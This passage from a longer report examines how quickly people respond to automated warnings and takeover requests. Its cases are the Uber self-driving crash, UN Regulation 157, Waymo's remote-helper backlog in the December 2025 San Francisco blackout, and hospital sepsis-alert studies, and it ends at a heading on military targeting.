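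The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when that one-second delay began and less than 4 metres away when it ended. Police tests found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Brakes need a moment to reach full force, so immediate full braking might not have prevented the collision, but it would have made the impact much slower. However, Uber's software limited braking to 0.71 g.

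The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console, where she had put the phone. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds.

### Which delays belonged to the car and which to the operator

The car took 5.4 seconds from detecting the pedestrian to sounding the alert, including the deliberate delay. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the crash, too late for anyone to use it to avoid the collision. Even the fastest average takeover time in the 129 studies was more than three times as long.

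The operator lost about five seconds by looking down. Once she looked up, she turned the wheel in about one second, faster than drivers in most takeover experiments. She noticed too late for quicker reflexes to have helped much.

The two delays ran at the same time, so a prompt response from either the operator or the car might have been enough. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and begin braking in time to avoid hitting her, and concluded that such an operator could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

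The Volvo's own safety systems might also have prevented the collision. Uber had switched them off during automated driving, partly because their radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with those systems on. Automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but a separate track test of the same model gave similar results.

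A warning alone would probably not have been enough. In the simulations, the Volvo's warning came 2.5 seconds before impact. The NTSB's braking figures imply that the driver had to apply full brakes about two seconds before impact to stop in time. That leaves half a second to react, too little for almost anyone who isn't already watching the road.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had begun replacing two-person teams with single operators, and supervisors rarely checked the video from inside the cars. Both made distraction more likely. The NTSB considered the operator's long distraction typical of people who monitor automation, and found that Uber had done too little to guard against it.

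After the crash, Uber kept the Volvo systems on, changed the software to remember an object's earlier positions and phased out the one-second delay. It also put two operators back in each car and installed cameras that raised an alert if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

### Ten seconds' notice under UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets minimum warning times for some cars now on sale. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive without continuous input from the driver. These systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing lanes of traffic. The original regulation limited them to 60 km/h, but the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. The UN adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles in June 2026, and they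 take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

When a lane-keeping system can no longer continue, Regulation 157 requires the following steps:

1. The car asks the driver to take over and suspends films or other distractions on its built-in screens.
2. It keeps driving and strengthens the warning after four seconds at the latest.
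3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" to bring itself to a stop. It may not begin earlier than ten seconds after the request.
4. It switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally by no more than 4 metres per second every second. If it can change lanes safely by itself, it should look for a better place to stop, such as the hard shoulder. Otherwise it stops in its own lane.

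At 130 km/h, the car travels about 361 metres in the ten seconds before it may begin to stop. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. In total, the car takes 19 seconds and about 524 metres to stop if it does not slow down earlier.

This distance matters for foreseeable events, such as reaching the driver's motorway exit. The car has to signal the driver to take over while it still has room to stop before the exit if nobody responds. At full speed, that means signalling at least half a kilometre before the exit.

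When an event is unexpected, the car has to request a takeover as soon as it detects the problem, however close that is. If the lane markings disappear 200 metres ahead, a car at 130 km/h gets there in 5.5 seconds, before the driver's ten seconds to take over are up. The system has to keep control of the car in the meantime. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver, using full braking force if necessary. Uber's test car in Tempe was designed to rely on its operator in that situation.

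An exception for severe failures, such as a loss of power or brakes, allows the car to begin its emergency stop immediately, so drivers cannot count on always having ten seconds.

### How the rule compares with the experiments

Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in the meta-analysis. Earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues cite also found that less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver but that ten seconds appears to be enough.

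Ten seconds would not be enough for everyone. The people who saw the 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a skewed shape that often fits response times, about nine in ten took longer than ten seconds. Many of them would surely have been faster with a more urgent warning. But at least one of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers took 25.7 seconds, and a car that began its stop after ten seconds at 130 km/h would have been stationary for almost seven seconds by then.

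The rule can still protect such drivers because the car can stop without them. In the payment example, the money went out if nobody responded, whereas here the car takes the safer action. Stopping still carries a risk, because a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard for everyone behind it, even with its lights flashing. A longer warning could therefore sometimes be safer if the road ahead is clear. The regulation allows this because it sets an earliest time for the stop but no fixed latest time.

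Drivers who have fallen asleep may need much more than ten seconds to take back control, so the regulation is meant to ensure that the car detects them before they have to take over. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. If the driver is deemed unavailable, the car sounds a warning, and after 15 seconds without a response it must issue a takeover request.

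The slowest case is a driver who passes out just after showing both signs. The car might take 30 seconds to notice, warn the driver for 15 and wait another 10 before it starts braking. Braking from 130 km/h takes nine more seconds, so the car would stop after 64 seconds and about 2.1 kilometres. The car drives itself throughout, so this is much less dangerous than a driver falling asleep in an ordinary car. It becomes serious only if the system also fails during that minute.

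The regulation deals less thoroughly with drivers who respond quickly but are not ready to drive. If the driver answers the request by taking hold of the wheel, the car must also confirm that the driver is attentive before it gives up control. Looking mainly at the road ahead or looking at the mirrors is enough. This check excludes a driver who grabs the wheel while still looking at a phone, but it does not show that the driver understands the traffic. The drivers in the experiment by Merat and colleagues would presumably have passed it long before their steering settled.

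After the driver takes over, the regulation lets the car reduce its steering assistance gradually while the driver gets used to steering again, and it forbids switching off emergency braking. Reducing assistance gradually seems a sensible response to those 35 to 40 seconds, but it is optional, and the ten-second limit covers only the time before the driver takes over.

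## Remote helpers for driverless taxis: the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

A driverless taxi has no driver to take over in unclear situations, so its software can send a question to a person in an office, sometimes thousands of miles away. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco triggered so many requests from Waymo's taxis that some stood in the road waiting for answers. According to the city, the taxis held up firefighters and an ambulance.

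### Advice instead of steering

The industry calls this arrangement remote assistance. A helper gives the car information or advice, such as whether a road is closed or how to get round an obstacle, but the car steers and brakes itself. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes in real time, much as a driver does after taking over from inside the car.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote helpers are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. A helper can serve many more cars than a programmer can supervise coding agents, because helpers only answer questions and don't watch the cars.

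In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote helpers. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that Aurora's driverless trucks have to stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo told Markey in its letter that its cars get an answer within seconds on average and can reject it. Most of the time, the car resolves the question itself before the helper replies.

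Network delays matter much more for remote driving. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 30 mph, a car travels 4 metres in that time, so the remote driver would see the road as it looked 4 metres back. Tesla lets its helpers drive remotely at up to 10 mph, which limits the distance to 1.3 metres for the same delay.

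Waymo's median transmission delay is 150 milliseconds each way for its US centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. If a car is standing at a junction and a helper needs 20 seconds to answer, the half-second round trip to the Philippines adds little. The road can still change during those 20 seconds, so the car has to check that the advice is still safe before acting on it.

### What happened on December 20

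A fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, so they halt, wait their turn and cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement Waymo published three days later. But sometimes a car first asked a remote helper to confirm that it was safe to cross, and did not move until the helper answered. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, when it ran far fewer cars.

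PG&E's times for the outage come from Smart Cities Dive (2025), and Waymo's times come from its answers to the state's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026). The mayor's message comes from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 1:09 pm | PG&E's main outage begins |
| About 3 pm | The outage peaks at about 130,000 customers. Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
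| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire truck |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and starts parking or recalling the rest of its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Waymo told a city hearing in March that requests had increased because its cars met more junctions where the traffic lights were out as the evening went on, according to The Voice of San Francisco. But the outage had peaked two hours before the surge, so something else may have contributed. The sun sets at about five in San Francisco in late December, and the cars may have sent more confirmation requests after dark.

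Waymo said it did not suspend the service sooner because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had been too optimistic.

### Where Waymo and the city disagree

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both put the number of stalled taxis at more than 1,500. They seem to have counted each stop as a separate car. Waymo told the regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car, which fits the city's count of at least 63 retrievals.

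These totals don't show how long the cars blocked the road, since a two-minute stop counts the same as a two-hour one. Waymo declined to give the durations at the hearing.

Waymo and the city also disagree about when the trouble began. Waymo reported no notable problems until about 5 pm, while Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency management department, said problems with the cars started "almost immediately".

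According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo told the regulator that it knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, and that it could not speculate about those workers' experience. Both accounts can be true, because a car can block an ambulance without anyone getting out to move it.

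Like the cars, city staff reporting blocked roads had to wait for people at Waymo. They called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo blamed the surge in requests from cars for these delays as well.

### How a backlog grows

Waymo has not published how many requests its cars sent that evening or how many helpers answered them, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 30 helpers each take 20 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 90 a minute. If the cars normally send 40 a minute, the helpers are free more than half of the time.

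If requests jump to 120 a minute, the backlog grows by 30 every minute. After ten minutes, 300 requests are waiting. A car that sends a new one then waits

300 ÷ 90 = 3.3 minutes

before a helper even looks at its question. If the surge ends at that point, the helpers need another six minutes to clear the backlog, because they can answer only 50 more requests a minute than arrive.

| What changes | Requests waiting after ten minutes | Wait for a new request |
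|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 3 min 20 s |
| Five more helpers from the start | 150 | 1 min 26 s |
| Fifteen more helpers after ten minutes | 300 | 2 min 13 s |
| Each answer takes 12 seconds | Hardly any | Almost none |
| Half of the requests are unnecessary, and the cars stop sending them | Hardly any | Almost none |
| Every four requests lead to one more | 700 | 7 min 47 s |

Extra helpers are much less useful if they arrive late. If the surge continues, the 15 helpers who arrive after 10 minutes need another 20 minutes to clear the backlog. Having 20 extra helpers from the start would have increased the company's capacity by two-thirds.

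The last row includes the extra requests that arise when stalled cars block others. A taxi that waits in a junction holds up the traffic behind it, and some of the taxis in that traffic ask for help getting past. If every four requests lead to one more, the 120 requests a minute become 160. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, that some taxis in the pictures from that evening were blocking other taxis. Helpers would then have to free the blocking cars first. If they answer requests in the order they arrive, they may tell a car to go ahead when it has no room to move.

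The backlog has a limit, because a waiting car usually has no reason to send more requests. But by the time the backlog reaches that limit, a large part of the fleet is standing still.

### Why ordinary days are a poor guide to staffing

A manager who looked only at ordinary days might conclude that the 30 helpers in the example were more than the company needed. If requests arrive independently at an average of 40 a minute, more than 90 would arrive in the same minute less than once in 100,000 years.

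That calculation fails in a blackout because the requests are no longer independent. Hundreds of cars meet the same problem in the same hour. Large fleets normally need less spare capacity per car because their cars run into difficulty at different times, but a shared cause removes this advantage.

Waymo's published figures allow a rough estimate of the wait. If all 829 cars had sent a request at once, and 70 helpers had taken 20 seconds to answer each one, the last car would have waited about four minutes. This assumes that every helper worldwide could stop all other work and that no car sent a second request.

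Waymo has four centres for its helpers so that the others can take over if one fails. This doesn't provide more helpers when demand triples. At the hearing, one supervisor was incredulous that the city might have to rely on helpers in the Philippines during an emergency. Distance could matter if those helpers know less about local conditions, but it can't explain the delays on December 20. Using a helper in the Philippines rather than the United States adds about a fifth of a second to each exchange, and the stops that Waymo counted lasted at least two minutes.

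### Asking fewer questions

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of confirmations its cars request. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, and cars there use that information when they reach dark signals. One decision about the region can then replace hundreds about single junctions. Waymo also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals so that it can respond sooner. At the hearing, its representatives said the company had also given its hotline staff more training, introduced a way to prioritize urgent problems and improved its staffing for large incidents. They would not say how many people it had added.

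With fewer confirmations, people have fewer chances to catch a mistake. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars handle dark signals well, but Waymo hasn't said how many of those crossings followed a helper's confirmation. The remedy also covers only one kind of request. After an earthquake, cars might send requests about rubble, fallen wires and closed bridges, which information about a power outage wouldn't resolve.

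A company can also reduce the number of cars. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its helpers are and can make fewer taxis available, bring in more helpers or move work to another centre. This seems the more general protection, because it works whatever kind of help the cars need.

### Was it a failure of planning?

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as the problems started.

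Waymo's own timeline supports him. Almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, and by then the main outage had lasted nearly five hours. But suspending the service would not have cleared the streets at once. Cars returning to a depot also have to cross dark junctions, and each crossing could have produced another request. That is a reason to recall the cars before the helpers fall behind.

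Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and used to advise the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup helpers for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman also think companies should meet extra permit requirements once their fleets grow beyond a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

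Smith speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have caused longer delays than the shortage of helpers alone would have. He also questions whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane to wait for a person belongs in level 4, the category for cars that can bring themselves to safety without human help. Level 3, in which the car may depend on a person to take over, might be more accurate.

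The critics have a strong case that Waymo could have foreseen the problem. Smith and Matthew Wansley, a law professor, had already called for emergency plans that allow for overwhelmed helpers. A paper that Wansley co-wrote two months before the blackout recommended that regulators make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies, Smart Cities Dive reports. A company could run part of such a test without cars, by sending its helpers several hundred recorded questions within ten minutes and measuring how long the last one goes unanswered.

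### A wrong answer in Austin

Even without a backlog, a helper can give the wrong answer. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required other drivers to wait. The car sent its remote helpers the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A helper in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

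The NTSB doesn't give the helper's response time, but it mentions only one other vehicle passing the bus between the question and the answer. The reply also came while the bus was still loading, early enough to be useful if it had been right. A slower reply might have been safer, because the bus might have left before the reply arrived. That isn't certain, since Waymo's cars had passed stopped school buses in Austin before, and in December the company had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars.

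Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence could have contributed, but neither seems likely because the helper was in Michigan. Its other question, about Waymo's claim that its cars can reject bad advice, is harder to dismiss because this car had correctly stopped on its own and then followed the helper's mistaken advice.

Nobody has yet explained the mistake, so it is unclear whether more time would have prevented it. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo told Markey that it measures its helpers' speed as well as their accuracy. Cutting the time per answer from 20 seconds to 12 would remove the backlog in the earlier example, but it could also lead to more mistakes like this one.

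### What regulators require now

California's new rules deal mainly with calls from emergency services. Since July 1, 2026, companies have had to answer these calls within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the car's situation. The same limit applies to a voice link that emergency workers can use beside the car. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) traces these requirements to a 2024 state law, which predates the blackout.

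Officials can also close an emergency zone to driverless cars, and the company must direct any cars inside to leave within two minutes, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Remote helpers need training and a driving licence, though a foreign licence is enough. The DMV, which issues the permits, can now limit a company's fleet size or operating area. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke the whole permit.

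Even if someone answers a call within 30 seconds, moving the car can take much longer. Since 2024, calls from the city's traffic centre to Waymo about stalled cars have taken an average of about 20 minutes to resolve, according to data that Fast Company obtained and Futurism reported.

Neither the Assembly's overview nor the DMV's announcement mentions a limit on how long a car may wait for a helper. Companies must report each "vehicle immobilization" and its length in minutes, but the term covers only stops in a traffic lane that end with someone retrieving the car or driving it. At most a few dozen of the 1,593 stops in the blackout would therefore qualify. The definition excludes, for example, a taxi that drove on after blocking a junction for 15 minutes until a helper answered. The utilities regulator's count of stops of two minutes or more can include such a case, but Waymo treats its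 regular reports of that count as confidential and disclosed the blackout figure as an exception.

There was no federal standard for remote assistance when Senator Edward J. Markey's office published its findings. The office announced a bill that would set standards for network delay and for helpers' locations and qualifications, and require companies to report more. The reports could be useful, but a limit on network delay would not have helped in San Francisco, where the cars were waiting for a free helper.

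Waymo kept growing after the blackout. In August 2026, the utilities regulator allowed it to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). In November, the DMV barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had entered an active construction zone and one had tried to get round police cars that were holding back traffic. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) explains that Waymo must show that its cars can detect such hazards and respond safely before the DMV lifts the ban. This condition tests the cars' own driving, not how quickly Waymo's helpers can answer a few hundred questions at once.

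## Sepsis alerts in hospitals: when the warning comes and when someone acts

A patient with sepsis may keep getting sicker while an alert goes unanswered, unlike a driverless taxi, which can stand still until a remote helper answers. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Antibiotics and fluids help, but the early signs, such as a fast pulse or confusion, have many other causes. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

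Many hospitals use software that reads patients' electronic records and alerts staff when the risk of sepsis looks high. The doctor or nurse who gets the alert may be on a ward round, at the end of a shift or dealing with another alarm. The alert helps only if it comes before they would have suspected sepsis and makes them act sooner.

### Quick and slow responses to TREWS

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a machine-learning system from Johns Hopkins University. Adams and colleagues published the best-known study of it in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals, and clinicians could confirm or dismiss each alert. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before anyone had started antibiotics.

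Adams and colleagues compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the other patients, including those whose alerts clinicians confirmed later, dismissed or never reviewed. After adjusting for symptoms on arrival and how ill patients were, they found that the first group was 18.7% less likely to die in hospital, a difference of 3.3 percentage points.

All of these patients had an alert, so the study did not compare TREWS with no alerts. It also did not assign quick responses at random. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that patients who waited longer may have had a small or overwhelmed care team, which could have harmed them with or without the alert.

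To illustrate how large this effect could be, suppose equally ill patients have a 12% chance of dying if they arrive on a quiet shift and an 18% chance on a busy one, however quickly someone confirms the alert.

| | Deaths on quiet shifts | Deaths on busy shifts | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within three hours | 96 of 800 | 72 of 400 | 168 of 1,200 (14.0%) |
| Not confirmed within three hours | 24 of 200 | 108 of 600 | 132 of 800 (16.5%) |

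Overall, mortality is 15% lower after a quick confirmation, even though confirming quickly prevented no deaths. Adjusting for how ill the patients were would not remove this difference, because they were equally ill. Doctors may also confirm obvious cases quickly and hesitate over unusual ones that are harder to treat. But they may hurry most for the sickest patients, which would make quick responses look less useful than they are.

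The size of the difference is another reason for caution. If each hour of delay raises mortality by 4%, treatment would have to start more than five hours earlier to lower mortality by 18.7%. A quick confirmation might save that much time for some patients, but that seems like a lot for an average across all patients.

A randomised trial could show the alerts on some wards and hide them on others. Busy shifts and difficult cases would then tend to be equally common in both groups. Such a trial would test the alert together with everything staff do in response, as *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, 2026) recommends. To isolate the effect of a faster response, researchers could give every ward the same alert and randomly choose some where it also triggers a phone call to a nurse.

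### Alerts that come after the doctor has acted

Epic, which makes electronic record systems, supplies one of the most widely used sepsis models in US hospitals. The first version scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Kamran and colleagues tested it on 77,582 hospital stays between 2018 and 2020 at the University of Michigan's medical center, where a score of six triggered an alert. Patients developed sepsis in 3,766 of these stays.

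They calculated its accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores. Their main measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Scores that count | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
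| Only those before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before clinicians ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. A model can therefore predict sepsis "early" and still tell staff only what they already suspect, as with this invented patient:

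| Time | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2:40 pm | The model reads a slightly raised pulse and temperature | 3 |
| 2:45 pm | A doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures and antibiotics | |
| 3:00 pm | The model reads the new orders and sends an alert | 9 |
| 3:30 pm | The patient meets the formal criteria | |

The alert came 15 minutes after the doctor had acted, but a standard evaluation would count it as a success because it came 30 minutes before the formal start of sepsis. Kamran and colleagues suspect that Epic's model did poorly before treatment partly because it used antibiotic orders as an input.

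Predicting sepsis earlier is also harder. Kamran and colleagues built a basic model that used information such as vital signs, nursing scores and past visits, but no orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Copying clinicians' suspicions therefore probably explains only part of the drop for Epic's model. The method may also exaggerate the drop because it used each patient's highest score, as many evaluations do according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Someone who stays for days without sepsis has more chances to get a high score than someone whose doctor orders antibiotics within hours.

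Still, a separate evaluation found the same timing problem. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023 and found that the median alert came zero minutes before sepsis began. About 31% of patients with an alert had sepsis at some point, but only 7.6% of alerts were correct within a six-hour window.

The formal criteria for sepsis may themselves be too late a target for prediction. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which many models learn to predict. A model that predicted sepsis six hours before the patient met that definition would still have been an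 hour later than the clinicians' average choice. Clinicians are probably slower on a busy ward than when reading a short case description, so the real gap may be smaller.

### A newer model and two randomised trials

In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals train on their own patients' data. It still learns to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it in 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, but most of its many alerts were false. A better AUROC doesn't show that patients get treatment sooner. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, included 11 studies of sepsis models, only three of which measured results in actual care.

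*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) tested alerts from a machine-learning model in a randomised trial at four children's emergency departments in Colorado. The model identified children who were likely to go into septic shock, a dangerous drop in blood pressure. Among 1,331 visits with suspected sepsis, 39.0% of the children whose clinicians received the alerts had antibiotics and a rapid dose of fluid within an hour, compared with 38.9% of the others. Shock was no less common with the alerts, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit or harm.

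The design may explain why the alerts changed so little. To limit false alarms, the developers aimed them at children whose clinicians already had some suspicion of sepsis, according to a registry entry on trials.co. The one-hour clock also started when someone suspected sepsis, so it would not capture any benefit from making clinicians suspicious sooner.

SCREEN, a much larger trial that Arabi and colleagues published in 2025, had a more encouraging but less clear result. It covered 60,055 patients in five Saudi hospitals and used a simple rule instead of machine learning, showing an alert when a patient had at least two of three warning signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state) within 12 hours. Wards switched from hidden to visible alerts in random order.

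According to Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of patients in the visible-alert group died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% in the hidden-alert group. After adjustment for the time period and differences between wards, mortality was 15% lower with visible alerts. The adjustment matters because the trial took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, and 11.8% of patients in the visible-alert group had Covid-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the hidden-alert group. The alerts may have reduced deaths, but that conclusion depends on how well the statistical model separates their effect from that of the pandemic.

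Doctors also acknowledged alerts much more often than they acted on them quickly. When alerts were visible, doctors acknowledged them for 72% of the patients who triggered one. Only 14% of patients with visible alerts had a lactate test, which can reveal poor blood flow, within 12 hours, compared with 10% of those with hidden alerts. In the same period, 14% of patients with visible alerts received intravenous fluids, compared with 7% of those with hidden alerts. Some patients with an alert didn't have sepsis and needed neither the test nor fluids, so these percentages don't measure how many cases staff neglected.

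### Shortening the time from alert to treatment

Alerts may work better when they also reach someone whose job is to take the next step. In a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, one hospital combined an early-warning flag with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. Patients also spent 24.1 of the first 28 days alive and out of hospital, instead of 22.5. The trial tested the flag and the message together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

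In a Thai hospital that already treated sepsis quickly, a machine-learning alert cut the median time to treatment from 50 minutes to 46. If each hour of delay raises mortality by 4%, saving four minutes would lower it by about 0.3%, and even the 42 minutes saved in the pharmacist trial would lower it by only about 3%. A trial would need a very large number of patients to detect either effect.

Another approach is to call for help automatically instead of waiting for staff to decide. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of a system that alerted a hospital's emergency team when it predicted that a patient would deteriorate. The team responded more often and fewer patients died, but the system was not specific to sepsis and the study showed only an association.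 *Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock* describes a system in which an automatic alert still goes to a person first, but a nurse has to assess the patient within ten minutes, which at least limits the delay at the slowest stage of the response.

Language models have sped up a different part of the process, the review of care after treatment. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026) tested a model that gathers information from a patient's record at discharge and checks whether the emergency doctor met a US quality standard for sepsis care. It does not draft orders or help during treatment. Normally, the hospital reviews only 20 cases a month, and doctors hear about them three to four months later, when they may hardly remember the patient.

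Boussina and colleagues randomly assigned 66 doctors to receive either prompt or usual feedback. Prompt feedback raised compliance with the standard from 70.1% to 82.9%, but did not significantly change deaths or intensive care admissions. Most of the improvement was in a fluid requirement that doctors can also meet by writing down why a patient needs less, so some of it may be better paperwork. Doctors in the prompt group also received feedback on more of their cases, so it is unclear from this trial how much of the improvement came from speed.

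### Why earlier alerts can slow the response

An earlier alert gives staff more time but is based on less evidence. To find the same number of sepsis cases sooner, a model has to flag patients with weaker signs, many of whom will never develop sepsis. Even a good model produces many false alarms because most patients don't have sepsis. If 50 of 1,000 patients develop it, and the model flags 40 of them along with 10% of the others, 95 of its 135 alerts are false.

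These false alarms take up time that staff need for the next alert. Suppose a hospital has ten sepsis cases a day, and its model can flag eight of them, either one, six or eight hours before a doctor would have noticed. One nurse is always on duty to check alerts, and each check takes ten minutes on average. The alerts arrive at random and the checking times vary, as in the queueing model for the programmer's six agents.

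| Hours of warning | Alerts per day | Correct alerts | Average wait for the nurse | Warning time left when the nurse arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40% | 2 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 6 | 100 | 8% | 23 minutes | 5 hours 37 minutes |
| 8 | 140 | 6% | 5 hours 50 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes |

In this invented example, an alert that fires earlier can reach the patient's bedside later. Up to a point, the extra warning easily makes up for the longer queue. Beyond that point, the nurse is almost always busy, and waiting uses up most of the added warning.

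The example also assumes that the nurse checks every alert with equal care. As with permission prompts, staff may pay less attention when most alerts need no action. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, according to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. If the nurse checked that share of alerts regardless of how urgent they looked, only about one of the eight real cases would get a response, however early the warning came. If the nurse instead checked 72%, the share that doctors acknowledged in SCREEN, almost six of the eight would get a response.

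Besides missing cases, sepsis alerts can raise false alarms, which Kamran and colleagues warn can lead to unnecessary antibiotics and draw staff away from patients who do have sepsis. In SCREEN, infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that can spread after antibiotic treatment, were slightly more common with visible alerts (0.6% of patients versus 0.5%).

The best time for an alert therefore depends on what staff are expected to do in response. If a nurse only has to measure a patient's blood pressure again, the hospital can send the alert early and tolerate many false alarms. An alert that interrupts a doctor or recommends antibiotics needs stronger evidence. A hospital could use both, sending a quiet early request for more measurements and an urgent alert only if those measurements look worse. The early requests would still take up nurses' time, so the hospital would have to count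 the extra checks as well as the urgent alerts.

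## Military targeting: seconds to object, and old data in a fast process

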